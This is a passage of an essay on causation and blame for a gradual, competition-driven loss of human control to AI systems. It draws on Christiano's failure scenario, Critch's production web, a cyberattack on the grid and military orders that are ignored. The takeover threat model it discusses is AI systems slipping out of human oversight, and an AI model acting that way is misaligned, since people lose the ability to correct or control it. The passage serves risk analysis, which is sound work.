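Suppose that after the ten firms have handed over control, a cyberattack stops the systems that run the power grid. Dependent systems fail too, and nobody remembers how to run anything by hand. Christiano expects an unrecoverable failure to begin in roughly this way, with a local shock during a war, a natural disaster or a serious cyberattack. Automated systems would then face conditions unlike those they trained on, and their failures would spread. The attack is the triggering cause, and the years of handovers are the structuring cause.

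Which one we should name depends on the comparison, as Hesslow argued. If we ask why the collapse came in March rather than February, we should name the attack. If we ask why this attack caused a collapse when a similar one twenty years earlier caused only a weekend without power, we should name the handovers. If serious shocks are common, robustness is a further reason to name the handovers, because another shock would soon have had the same effect. If only a once-in-a-thousand-years attack could have brought the grid down, the attack deserves more emphasis.

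Most people would probably still call the attack the cause, because it was recent, abnormal and deliberate, and people ordinarily select causes with those features. If an inquiry did the same, the attackers would be caught, but the grid would be rebuilt with the same weaknesses.

The general's death is a simpler case because the terrorist intended the wiring to kill, whereas nobody designed the country's dependence on its machines. The gradual loss may also have no trigger. Christiano imagines military leaders who issue an order and find that it is ignored. They learn then that they have lost control, but they may have lost it years before.

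### Whether blaming a process excuses everyone

Naming competition as the cause could excuse everybody, because any of the ten chief executives could correctly say that the others would have gone ahead regardless. Krueger objected to the word "accident" for a similar reason, that it excuses people who should have known better.

The reply is that people can share responsibility for an outcome even if none of them is the cause of it. Critch explains the production web in two ways. One attributes the disaster to many agents who each played a significant part, with none primarily responsible, and the other attributes it to competitive pressure. Critch compares the two explanations to chemistry and biology, which describe the same body without contradicting each other. Each explanation also suggests a different change, either to what the agents want or to how hard they have to compete.

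In the example of the ten firms, "it made no difference" is a weaker excuse than it sounds. It is true in hindsight, when all ten have handed over, but a board that was still deciding didn't know what the others would do. On the invented numbers, people had a 94.7% chance of losing control if that board refused and a 99.2% chance if it went ahead. Few people would think it acceptable to add 4.5 percentage points to the risk of a country losing control of its own affairs in order to save on wages.

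Any four firms together could have prevented the outcome, although no single firm could have. A chief executive who says that refusing alone was pointless still has to explain why the firm never looked for three others to refuse with it. Competition law might have forbidden such an agreement, in which case the legislators who could have changed the law bear some of the responsibility instead.

A comment by Thomas Krendl Gilbert (tkgilbert), who contributed to Critch's idea, helps to identify such people. He would explain these failures by the roles in a market rather than by particular firms, and would ask whether there are monopolies or unions, where regulation fits in, and whether companies are likely to capture their regulators. Particular people decide most of those things. A firm that lobbied against a rule requiring firms to keep trained staff is therefore more blameworthy than one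 that merely followed its competitors, although their handovers contributed equally.

This reply has limits. In one of Critch's versions, countries with strict rules lose business to countries with looser ones, so regulators are nearly as replaceable as firms and only an international agreement would help. Courts would also struggle to hold anyone liable, because every handover was lawful. And if we divide responsibility among every manager, voter and customer who enjoyed the cheap goods, each share may be too small to make anybody act.

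Dividing responsibility beforehand is more useful, because people can still act on it. In the ten-firm example, the government could have required four firms to keep enough trained staff to work without AI, and paid them for the extra cost. The other six could then have competed as hard as they liked.
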